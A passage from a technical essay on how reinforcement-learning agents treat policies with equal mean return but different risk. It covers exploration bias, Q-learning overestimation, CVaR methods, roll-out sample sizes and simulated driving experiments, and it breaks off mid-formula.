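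The theorem applies exactly to the steady and erratic policies, since the erratic policy returns 9.95 points above or below 9 with equal chance. Suppose the agent's first erratic trip runs into the jam. Its average for the erratic policy is then −0.95, so it drives steadily and tries the short cut again only when it explores. If the short cut is clear on the first trip, the average is 18.95, so the agent keeps using it and soon meets jams that bring the average down. The agent therefore corrects overestimates quickly and underestimates slowly, so at any given time it is more likely to have an underestimate. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the setting in most of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the agent explores the short cut only about seven times in the first million trips.

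A calculation with constant exploration shows how strong the effect is. Let $X$ be the sum of all erratic returns so far, minus 9 for each erratic trip. The agent rates the erratic policy above the steady one when $X$ is positive. It then takes the short cut on a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of trips, compared with $\varepsilon/2$ when $X$ is negative. Each erratic trip changes $X$ by zero on average, so the mean of $X$ stays at zero. But $X$ changes far more often when it is positive, so it typically gets further from zero on that side, by a factor of

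$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}}.$$

For the mean to stay at zero, $X$ must be negative more often than positive by the same factor. At $\varepsilon = 2\%$ the factor is about 10, so the agent rates the erratic policy above the steady one only about 9% of the time. The factor grows as the agent explores less.

Haupt and Narayanan's proof for shrinking exploration relies on the last time $X$ crossed zero, which was usually long ago. If $X$ is positive now, it must have stayed positive through every erratic trip since. A fair random walk stays positive for $n$ steps with a probability of roughly $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or about 0.6% for 10,000 steps.

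Psychologists call the same mechanism the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March described in 2001. Researchers have used it to explain apparently risk-averse choices in experiments and executives' risk-taking. Earlier theory assumed that people avoid an option completely after a bad experience with it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias remains even if people only sample that option less often.

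The theorem requires that one of the best actions has a guaranteed payoff and that the others have symmetric payoffs. When Haupt and Narayanan simulated three actions with equal average payoffs, none of them guaranteed, the algorithm still favoured the least variable one, but not with near certainty. They also report that it chose a guaranteed payoff of 10 over a skewed, exponentially distributed one with near certainty. But they give that distribution a rate of 10, which would make its mean 0.1, so the averages are equal only if they meant a mean of 10.

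The effect can also outweigh a small difference in means for a while. In another simulation, the risky action gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, while the safe action always gave 0. After 1,000 rounds, the algorithm still chose the safe action more than half the time.

### Rare crashes reverse the early preference

The theorem describes the long run. Early in training, an agent's preference depends on the returns it usually sees, which differ greatly between policies with the same mean and variance. Suppose an agent tries the steady policy and one other policy once each.

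| Other policy | Usual return | Rare return | Chance that it looks better than steady after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −90 (1%) | 99% |
| Erratic | 18.95 or −0.95 | none | 50% |
| Windfall | 8 | 108 (1%) | 1% |

The agent is therefore most likely to adopt the policy that crashes and least likely to adopt the one with an occasional bonus, the opposite of what a cautious designer would want.

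An agent that adopts the fast policy keeps using it until it crashes, which takes 100 fast trips on average. If the crash comes within the first 99 fast trips, as it does 63% of the time, the policy's average drops below 9 and the agent switches to driving steadily. After a crash on the 20th fast trip, for example, the fast policy's total is 80 points below what steady driving would have earned, and the agent needs 81 clean fast trips before it prefers the fast policy again. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, the agent needs more than 8,000 trips to make that many fast trips through exploration. The agent becomes cautious only after a crash, which may be acceptable in a simulator, but a designer could not rely on this for a car that learns on the road.

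### Restoring neutrality

Haupt and Narayanan give two ways to remove the bias. One is to divide each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action. If that probability is $\pi$ and the payoff's variance is $\sigma^2$, the running total's variance grows by $\sigma^2/\pi$ on a fraction $\pi$ of rounds, which averages $\sigma^2$ per round for any $\pi$. The total then moves equally fast above and below zero, so it is positive half the time.

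Dividing by the probability itself makes the estimate of each action's mean unbiased, but it also makes the total move faster below zero than above it, so the agent favours the variable action. Haupt and Narayanan found this in a simulation, and the calculation for constant exploration gives the same result.

| Exploration rate $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary average | Divided by $\sqrt{\pi}$ | Divided by $\pi$ |
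|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 50% | 97% |

The percentages are the share of time that the agent rates the erratic policy above the steady one. The agent can therefore favor one policy even when its estimate of each mean is unbiased.

The square-root method works only if exploration declines more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, and its proof covers only two actions with returns centred on zero. Centring matters because dividing by $\sqrt{\pi}$ also magnifies the mean, so a return of 9 from an action with a 1% probability would count as 90. In a simulation, adding a third action that always returned −1 brought back the preference for the certain return.

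The other correction adds a bonus to the average of any action the agent has seldom tried. If the agent has taken action $a$ on $N_a$ of $t$ rounds, the bonus is

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\rho$ is a constant. With $\rho = 2$, an action tried seven times in a million rounds gets a bonus of about 2.8, more than the whole range of a payoff between −1 and 1, so the agent goes back to it. An action tried 500,000 times gets about 0.01. This method works for any number of tied actions if $\rho$ is large enough. With $\rho = 0.02$, the simulated agent still preferred the certain payoff.

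A later version, *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), applies the same three theorems to recommendation systems without extending them. It notes that the variation can come from measurement. A shop's algorithm may favour products whose appeal to customers it can measure precisely over others that are equally good. Similarly, a noisy sensor in the reward calculation could make a driving agent avoid a policy whose true returns are steady.

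Whether to correct the bias depends on the application. Haupt and Narayanan worry about lending, where an algorithm may reject applicants who have variable credit records but are as likely to repay as others. In the running example, a neutral agent would drive fast on half its trips and crash on one trip in 200. A designer who wants steady driving might welcome the bias, but asking for steadiness explicitly would be safer, because the accidental preference depends on the exploration schedule and the order of good and bad trips.

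### Why Q-learning can favour noisy options

Another bias pushes in the opposite direction. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. The estimates contain errors, and the maximum tends to select an action whose error is positive. In 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, showed that this can make Q-learning perform very badly when rewards are random. He compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize.

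His example is roulette. The agent can choose between 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which earns nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning with an ordinary learning rate valued each bet at more than 22 dollars. It updated all the actions equally often, so the hot stove effect did not contribute to the overestimate.

The bias is present even when all the actions are equally good. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), if $m$ actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. This is about 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

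An agent can therefore prefer a state just because it offers many noisy options. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) uses a textbook example by Sutton and Barto in which one choice leads to eight actions whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After the agent tries each action once, the highest of its eight estimates will be about 1.3 on average. In a similar test, *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) found that after few episodes, Q-learning was likely to choose the side with noisy rewards over a guaranteed reward of 0, even though the guaranteed reward was better.

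Suppose a car can drive steadily for a return of 9 or enter a district with three shortcuts, each with the same returns as the erratic policy. After trying each once, the agent estimates that the best shortcut is worth 18.95, unless all three were jammed. Its estimate for the district therefore averages about 16.5, although the district's true value is 9.

When crashes are rare, the overestimate is smaller but lasts longer. If the district instead contains three fast routes and the agent has tried each 50 times, there is a 94% chance that at least one has had no crash yet. The agent values that route at 10, so it prefers the district to driving steadily.

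The two biases arise in different conditions. The hot stove effect occurs when an agent chooses which data to collect and explores little. In Haupt and Narayanan's bandit problem, the payoff ends the round, so the estimates include no maximum over later actions. Overestimation requires a later choice where estimation errors can change which option looks best. A choice between one uncertain option and one certain option is enough, and the bias can occur even with a fixed data set. It fades as the estimates improve, but this can be slow because an agent that explores mainly around its current best action tends to pick the actions with the largest overestimates, as *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) notes.

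A driving agent can have both biases at once. Early in training, it may enter a noisy district too often because it overestimates the best route there, while underestimating particular routes whose first returns were low. Neither theory predicts which effect will be stronger in a large neural network.

*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) argues that overestimation is not always harmful, because it encourages exploration of noisy regions. This exploration helps if those regions have high returns and hurts if they have low ones. When the mean returns are equal, it affects only the spread of returns.

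Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates based on different experience. The agent uses one set to select the action that looks best and the other to estimate its value. An error that made the action look good in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second. The method can underestimate the value of the best action, because the selected action may not be the best. If all the actions have the same mean, however, the selection doesn't matter, so the estimate is right on average. In the district with three short cuts, the estimate would average 9. The tie would then remain, and the agent would still have no reason to drive steadily.

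The two estimates have been harder to keep separate in neural-network versions. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain that the standard version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator, so the two make similar errors and some overestimation persists. They instead train two outputs of one network on different samples of experience, with each output supplying the other's targets. This reduced overestimation further and gave better scores than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. These results don't show whether an agent favours more variable returns when average returns are equal, so a designer would have to check that separately.

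### Learned distributions that never settle

A designer who wants to break ties by variance or CVaR might read the spread of returns from a distributional agent. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) shows that ties can make this unreliable. When the agent repeatedly updates its return distributions, each time using the action it currently rates best, the mean returns converge quickly to their optimal values, but the distributions may never converge.

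Their example has one state that leads to a second, where the agent chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of 1 or −1. Both options average 0. Suppose the agent breaks the tie using its stored return distribution for the first state. It gambles if that distribution is a certain 0, and takes the certain 0 otherwise. Each update then reverses the choice. If the two options were the steady and fast policies instead, the stored mean would stay at 9 while the stored variance alternated between 0 and 99 forever.

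This tie-breaking rule is artificial, but a small estimation error has a similar effect when the means are nearly equal. Suppose the fast policy's true mean is 9.01 and the agent estimates it at 8.99. The agent then stores the steady policy's distribution. The stored mean is off by only 0.01, but the stored distribution leaves out the fast policy's crashes.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to a single answer if the agent ranks the optimal policies in any fixed order and always uses the first one available. A designer could put policies with lower true variance first and use a further rule when variances are equal. However, an agent that breaks ties by its *current estimates* of the variance may not meet this condition, because the order can change as it learns. The exact method in the section on lower variance avoids the problem by computing the optimal means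 first and then minimising variance.

They left open whether the instability matters in practice, and suggested that gradual training reduces it by averaging the distributions from successive updates. That would stop the alternation, but the average may not describe either policy. For example, the average of the steady and fast distributions describes an agent that tosses a coin before every trip to choose between the two policies. The most direct remedy is to hold the final policy fixed and re-estimate its return distribution in separate roll-outs.

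### What a few hundred roll-outs can show

Flageat, Lim and Cully write in *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) that researchers commonly run a trained policy about 200 times and report the average return. To show what this average can miss, they describe two policies for a breakfast robot. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the other makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. The two have equal expected returns, but they think most users would choose the consistent robot.

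They propose ranking policies by a lower confidence bound,

$$\mathrm{LCB} = \text{mean return} - \alpha \times \text{spread},$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$. (This $\alpha$ is a price for spread and has nothing to do with the level in CVaR.) Since the formula applies only after training, a designer can try several values of $\alpha$ without training the agent again. For the spread, they recommend the median absolute deviation: find the median return, measure each return's distance from it, and take the median of those distances.

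Flageat and colleagues compared four training methods on two simulated robots, a four-legged Ant and a two-legged HalfCheetah. SAC and TD3 are widely used actor-critic algorithms. Evolution strategies (ES) make random changes to the policy's parameters and move towards changes that raise the return of whole episodes. R-ES also penalises the standard deviation of the return over 32 repeated episodes. The table shows their results with random starting positions, using 256 roll-outs per policy and ten training runs per method.

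| Method | Ant: mean return | Ant: spread | HalfCheetah: mean return | HalfCheetah: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 5,656 | 150.9 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 3,400 | 100.3 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 2,457 | 154.1 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 2,450 | 100.3 |

The training method affects the spread, even among SAC, TD3 and ES, none of which penalises it. Flageat and colleagues suggest that ES finds more consistent policies because it optimises the average return over many slightly changed versions of a policy, which favours policies that tolerate disturbance. On the Ant, both ES methods had less spread than SAC and TD3 under every kind of noise tested. But on the HalfCheetah, plain ES had more spread than TD3 in four of the five noise settings, so they overstate the result by calling ES consistently more reproducible.

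Most of these comparisons involve large differences in mean return. On the Ant, R-ES is preferable to SAC only if the designer would give up more than about 1,300 points of mean return to remove one point of spread. The closest means are those of ES and R-ES on the HalfCheetah, which differ by 0.3%, while R-ES has about 35% less spread. This is good evidence that policies with nearly the same average can differ greatly in consistency, and that a designer can get the more consistent one with little loss of mean return.

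Driving is a harder test of the recommended measure, because what happens on a small minority of trips doesn't affect the median absolute deviation. The fast policy returns exactly 10 on 99% of trips, so its median is 10 and its median absolute deviation is 0. The steady policy's deviation is also 0, so the lower confidence bound cannot separate the two policies at any value of $\alpha$. The measure can fail even for the breakfast robot. If all superb breakfasts score the same, more than half the returns equal the median, and the burnt eggs don't affect the measured spread.

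Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because a few outliers hardly affect it. That is useful when outliers are measurement errors, but in driving they may be crashes. The interquartile range, their alternative, also misses an event that happens on 1% of trips. They report similar overall trends with the standard deviation, which would be the better choice here because it responds to crashes.

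As with CVaR, no measure of spread helps if the sample contains no crash. The fast policy crashes in 1% of roll-outs, so a sample of 200 contains no crash with probability $0.99^{200} = 0.134$. The estimated standard error is then 0, and the designer has no sign that the average is too high.

The sample average is unreliable even when the sample includes crashes. The true standard error of the mean over 200 trips is $9.95/\sqrt{200} = 0.70$ points, and each crash lowers the average by half a point.

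| Crashes in 200 fast trips | Average return | Probability | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13% | Fast is better |
| 1 | 9.5 | 27% | Fast is better |
| 2 | 9 | 27% | Exact tie |
| 3 or more | 8.5 or less | 32% | Steady is better |

To distinguish the fast policy's mean from the steady policy's when they differ by 0.1 points, or six seconds of driving, the gap has to be about two standard errors. This requires

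$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 9.95}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 40{,}000$$

roll-outs. Even then, random error would make the measured gap smaller than two standard errors in about half of such tests. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the designer needs about 80,000 roll-outs. Comparing the fast and erratic policies takes twice as many roll-outs of each, because both averages are uncertain.

Putting an upper limit on the crash rate takes less data. If a policy completes $n$ trips without a crash, its crash rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. With 200 clean trips, the limit is about 1.5%, which does not rule out the fast policy. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trips. Designers need fewer roll-outs at simulated junctions where agents crash in a large share of episodes, but the results may not carry over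 to ordinary roads.

### Miles on real roads

Fatal crashes on real roads are far rarer than crashes in the running example. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American traffic, where human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a similar death rate to within 20%.

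Less serious outcomes happen more often, so testing for them takes fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, published a study of far more driverless miles than that, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They found significantly fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks. But at the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles would result in only about 0.6 deaths on average, so a fleet with that rate would have more than an even chance of causing none.

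Showing that two policies are equally safe is even harder. An operator would have to drive about 84 billion miles under each policy to distinguish 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.1 at two standard errors. An operator who treats two policies as tied on fatal crashes is therefore relying on a simulator or on less serious events, and has to assume that these predict deaths equally well for both policies.

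## What driving experiments have found

Serious crashes on real roads are too rare for most comparisons between policies, so researchers usually test risk-sensitive driving agents in simulators. In these tests, the agents mostly crash less often than agents trained on expected return. That alone doesn't settle how to choose between policies with equal average return. A risk-sensitive agent might crash less because it gives up some average return, or because it has learned to drive better and earns more on average too. None of the studies below matched its policies for mean return, so we also have to compare the policies' mean returns, or their speeds where a study doesn't report the mean.

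### Caution that keeps the car from finishing

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* describes an agent that learns to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a motorway. The agent controls only its own acceleration. A crash scores −50 and an unfinished manoeuvre scores 0. A finished turn scores between 10 and 60 points and a finished merge between 5 and 80, with more points for finishing sooner. The network takes the CVaR level as an extra input, so a user can make the agent more or less cautious after training. The baselines include DDPG, an actor-critic method that maximises expected return, and D4PG, which learns the distribution of the return but still maximises its mean.

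In traffic like that of training, both the agent at a level of 2% and DDPG finished all 100 test episodes of each task without a crash. Their results differed when the other vehicles were faster and more numerous. The table gives percentages of 100 episodes from one such test, in which the other vehicles could drive up to 10 m/s faster than before.

| Agent | Left turn: crashed | Left turn: finished | Merge: crashed | Merge: finished |
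|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR level 2% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| CVaR level 10% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| CVaR level 30% | 0 | 100 | 1 | 43 |
| CVaR level 60% | 2 | 98 | 2 | 76 |
| CVaR level 100% | 23 | 77 | 11 | 79 |
| DDPG | 19 | 81 | 4 | 96 |
| D4PG | 2 | 98 | 10 | 90 |

The cautious settings avoided every crash on the left turn and still completed it. On the merge, the two most cautious settings avoided crashes mainly by not merging. They completed between 1% and 11% of merges across all six tests with changed traffic. The paper's claim that success rates stayed high therefore holds only for the left turn.

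The paper's tables omit mean returns, but we can work out which agent had the higher mean on the merge. If a finished merge earns $s$ points on average, DDPG's mean is $0.96s - 2$. At a level of 2%, the cautious agent's mean is $0.04s$, or less if its merges take longer. Since $s$ is above 5, DDPG's mean is higher. The cautious agent gave up most of its expected return to avoid a 4% crash rate, so it was not choosing between policies with equal expected return.

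Some of the benefit of a lower level may also come from correcting a weakness in this particular network rather than from risk aversion. At 100% the agent should be risk-neutral, yet it crashed on 15% of left turns even in familiar traffic, where DDPG never crashed. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs, which would help to separate these two effects.

The agent's risk measure is also closer to variance than its name suggests. The critic approximates the return by a normal distribution, for which CVaR at a given level is the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. The agent therefore ranks actions with equal means purely by variance. Under this approximation, the fast, erratic and windfall policies of the running example would all have a 5% CVaR of −11.5, although the true values are −10, −0.95 and 8. The printed formula also uses the wrong multiples. It subtracts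 0.79 standard deviations at a level of 2% and 0.29 at 100%, instead of 2.42 and 0. If the code follows the formula, the most cautious setting was much less cautious than its label implies.

Li and colleagues also saw excessive caution when they varied the CVaR level of their driving agent. At very low levels, the agent treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze. They chose a level of 25%.

### Blindness to success

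An agent can also be too cautious because it has never learned from its good episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success". The standard CVaR policy gradient uses only the worst returns in each batch, so a good strategy may never influence the gradient.

Suppose an agent drives steadily on 90% of trips and on the other 10% tries a new route that always returns 10. The new route is better whatever the agent's attitude to risk. But with CVaR at 5%, the gradient uses only the worst five trips in a batch of 100. These all return 9, so every weight in the gradient is 0. The policy stays the same, so the next batch is just as uninformative.

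Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a tail barrier of width $\beta$ if the lowest fraction $\beta$ of its returns are identical. Their Theorem 1 covers barriers wider than the CVaR level $\alpha$. If each batch has $N$ episodes, the probability that the agent escapes its blindness within $n$ training steps is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

The agent can escape only if less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the returns in a batch are at the barrier, but each episode ends there with probability at least $\beta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample proportion strays from the true probability, makes such a batch very unlikely when $N$ is large. In any other batch the gradient is zero, so the policy doesn't change and the same argument applies to the next step. With $N = 400$, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 25\%$, the chance of escape in a million steps is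 below one in ten million. Larger batches make the bound smaller. The bound is uninformative for narrow barriers, since with the same $N$ and $\alpha$ but $\beta = 10\%$, it exceeds 1 by the eighth step.

A small maze illustrates the problem. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The expected deduction is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose on the extra steps of the long path. The short path therefore has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at 5%.

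| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expected return | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional agent trained on CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

The standard CVaR agent learned to avoid the guard but never learned to reach the goal. It took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. On the CVaR objective, it still scored better than the agent trained on expected return (−32 against −63), and its return had no variance. A designer who looked only at the spread or the worst outcomes would therefore prefer it to the agent that took the short path, even though it never reaches the goal.

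The first of two remedies is to lower $\alpha$ gradually. It starts at 100%, which is ordinary expected return, and falls linearly to its target over the first 80% of training steps, so the agent learns from good episodes early on. This failed in the maze when used alone, because the nearly risk-neutral agent came to prefer the short path and had stopped trying the long one by the time $\alpha$ was low.

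In the second remedy, a sampler makes training harder by finding the conditions that preceded the worst episodes, such as a frequent guard or a high fee, and using them more often. Importance sampling weights correct for this change. A fifth of the episodes still use the original conditions, in case different ones become dangerous as the agent learns. This remedy also failed on its own, because the agent still learned only from low returns.

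With both remedies, the agent could learn from successful strategies in bad conditions, and it took the long path. Its mean return was 2 points lower than that of the agent trained on expected return, but its CVaR was 56 points higher. The mean returns were close to equal, though the experiment used a maze rather than a road.

In one driving task, an agent follows another car for 30 seconds, as closely as possible without hitting it. The car in front chooses a random action every 1.5 seconds. It has a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. The agent sees the other car's position 0.7 seconds late. It earns reward for staying close behind in the same lane at a similar speed, and loses points for every time step in which the cars overlap.

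The agent trained on expected return occasionally hit the car in front. The standard CVaR agent stayed too far back, and its CVaR at 1% (the average return over the worst 1% of episodes) was even worse than the first agent's. Greenberg and colleagues' agent kept a moderately larger gap, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided all the accidents. Its CVaR at 1% was 28% better than the baselines'.

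They plot the returns but give no crash rate or mean return for this task, and their confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, not from repeated training runs. We therefore can't tell how much average return the larger gap cost. (In a third task, allocating computer servers, their method had a 44% lower CVaR cost than the agent trained on expected return and a 7% higher average cost.)

Blindness to success may not be why the standard agent failed at driving, since it was measured only in the maze. With 400 episodes per batch and $\alpha = 1\%$, the agent learned from at most four episodes from each batch, and noise alone might have spoiled its training.

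### Fewer crashes and a higher average

In other experiments, risk-averse agents have crashed less without earning less reward on average. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a car to drive fast over rough ground. The reward was the car's speed towards the next checkpoint, and in simulation a rollover ended the episode with no reward. Their agent maximises a CVaR that also accounts for uncertainty about the return distribution. Several networks each predict a distribution, and the agent pools these predictions before calculating CVaR.

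Suppose four of five networks predict that the fast policy always returns 10, while the fifth predicts a 20% crash rate. The pooled distribution has a 4% crash rate, so its CVaR at 5% is −70. If the agent averaged the five separate CVaRs instead, the result would be −10. Pooling therefore makes the agent avoid actions whose risks the networks disagree about. The agent also starts with a low speed limit, which rises only as long as raising it improves the pooled CVaR.

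The table gives averages over five simulated training runs of 250,000 steps each. SAC is the baseline.

| Agent | Flat ground: rollovers | Flat ground: final speed (m/s) | Bumpy ground: rollovers | Bumpy ground: final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a limit on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| CVaR of a fitted normal distribution | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
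| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

RACER had about a quarter as many rollovers as SAC and ended up faster. Both the pooled uncertainty and the speed limit reduced rollovers, but most of the reduction remained when either was removed. The agent that assumed normally distributed returns trained unstably and did badly, which is a further reason to distrust that assumption when the main risk is a rare, very low return.

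These figures count failures throughout training, so they don't give the crash rate of the finished policies. Stachowicz and Levine also trained a physical one-tenth-scale car. RACER failed twice and finished with a lap time of 5.2 seconds, compared with four failures and 5.9 seconds for SAC. The main text doesn't give the number of training runs, and six failures are too few for a firm comparison. If both methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time.

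"RACER: Epistemic Risk-Sensitive RL Enables Fast Driving with Fewer Crashes" says that when two outcomes have equal expected value, the certain one is preferable to the uncertain one. Its results do not test this principle, because RACER both failed less often and drove faster. The paper suggests that rare failures cause large errors in an ordinary critic, which then estimates everything else less accurately. If so, risk aversion can help even a designer who cares only about average speed. However, speed dropped sharply when the agent considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or fewer.

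Li and colleagues found a similar pattern at simulated junctions without traffic lights. Their agent gains 50 points for arriving and loses 50 for a collision, with smaller reward terms for lane keeping, smooth control, progress and distance from other vehicles. It maximises the average of the 25% CVaRs from five networks. A safety filter then adjusts the agent's actions so that it doesn't approach obstacles too quickly, and applies a wider margin when the agent's uncertainty is high.

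Each agent was trained three times and tested both on ordinary trips and on left turns in dense traffic. The violation rate is the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules; collisions are not reported separately.

| Agent | Ordinary: violations | Ordinary: mean reward | Ordinary: speed (m/s) | Dense: violations | Dense: mean reward | Dense: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
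| SAC | 21.1 | 61.1 | 8.5 | 35.3 | −51.9 | 8.7 |
| SAC with a limit on expected cost | 12.4 | 28.1 | 7.6 | 23.1 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble SAC | 15.2 | 90.9 | 7.9 | 28.5 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| CVaR without the filter | 10.1 | 106.9 | 7.8 | 15.5 | 45.2 | 7.5 |
| CVaR with the filter | 4.5 | 115.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 6.7 |

The best test of the risk measure itself is the comparison between ensemble SAC and the CVaR agent without the filter. On ordinary trips, the CVaR agent had a third fewer violations than ensemble SAC at almost the same speed. The CVaR agent also learned a full return distribution, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since a distributional agent without risk aversion still had violations in 14.6% of episodes.

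Of the agents compared in the driving studies, these two come closest to having equal means. If the reported standard deviations are across the three training runs, their mean rewards on ordinary trips differ by about one standard error and their violation rates by about one and a half, so there is only weak evidence that the rewards differ or that risk aversion reduced violations. The difference in violations is larger in dense traffic, at about two standard errors. Li and colleagues do not report how much the reward varied between trips, so we can't check whether return variance would have identified the safer agent.

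The risk-averse agents in the table had a higher mean reward than SAC, even though SAC is meant to maximise expected reward (plus a small bonus for randomness). If SAC had learned perfectly, no other agent could have a much higher mean. SAC must therefore have missed a policy that was safer and had a higher mean reward, and the risk-averse agents came closer to that policy. Someone who favours maximising expected return could accept these results and conclude only that SAC needs better training.

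The filter was useful only when its margins could adapt. With fixed margins, violations on ordinary trips were just as low, at 4.6%, but the car ran out of time in 86% of episodes. The adaptive version relaxes its margins except in roughly the 5% of cases with the highest uncertainty, and with it the car completed 92% of trips.

### Putting the risk into the reward

If the fast policy is unacceptable, the designer could change the reward and still maximise average return. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, using junctions without traffic lights in the driving simulator CARLA. They argue that if the reward penalises a collision only when it happens, a car stuck behind an obstacle may drive into it, because the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for the crash.

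They therefore deduct points whenever the car is too close to another vehicle or an obstacle. Part of the deduction is based on fixed distances, and the rest on worst-case stopping distances, or on the time to collision if the vehicles' paths cross. When one car follows another, they assume that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for 0.3 seconds before braking gently. Under the limits they chose, the desired gap is about 7.4 metres when both cars are travelling at 6 m/s. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts.

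All the agents use DQN, a standard method that maximises expected return. The table compares two rewards at three traffic densities, expressed relative to the maximum density. The first reward covers progress, traffic rules, driving style and comfort, and the second adds the risk term.

| Density | Risk term | Collisions (%) | Left the road (%) | Completed (%) | Mean return | Standard deviation |
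|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 35.5 | 0.2 | 64.0 | 0.21 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 19.6 | 7.3 | 73.1 | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| 0.75 | No | 53.9 | 0.1 | 45.5 | −0.49 | 2.23 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 30.5 | 8.9 | 60.6 | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| 1.0 | No | 62.7 | 0.0 | 36.3 | −1.04 | 2.43 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 38.8 | 12.8 | 48.4 | −0.10 | 1.82 |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. This figure matches the fall in percentage points, while the relative fall is about 42%. Average speed hardly changed, but the car left the road much more often, perhaps because it swerved to keep its distance. If we count leaving the road as a failure too, the improvement is between 9 and 15 percentage points. They don't give the number of training runs, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

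The spread of the returns also shrank. If the figures in the last column are standard deviations across episodes, the risk term reduced return variance by 40% to 44%, although the agent's objective doesn't include variance. The paper doesn't report whether all the agents were scored with the same reward formula, so the comparison of returns is less certain than the comparison of collisions.

The new reward probably helped because it gave the agent feedback more often. Suppose the fast policy has a close call on 30% of trips, and the designer deducts 1 point for each. Its mean drops from 9 to 8.7, which breaks the tie with the steady policy. The agent is also penalized on 30 trips in 100 instead of only on the one that ends in a crash. An objective based on variance or CVaR does not add this feedback by itself, because the agent is still penalized only when it crashes.

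The experiment by Abouelazm and colleagues is good evidence that a designer can make driving safer by rewriting the reward, without a risk-sensitive objective. They did not train a risk-sensitive agent for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which approach works better. A designer could also use both, as Li and colleagues do by combining CVaR with a penalty for getting too close.

### What simulators cannot show

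Agents in these simulators crash far more often than real cars, and this changes what CVaR does. Suppose all trips without a crash have the same return $g$, a crash lowers the return by $D$, and the crash rate $p$ is at most $\alpha$. Then

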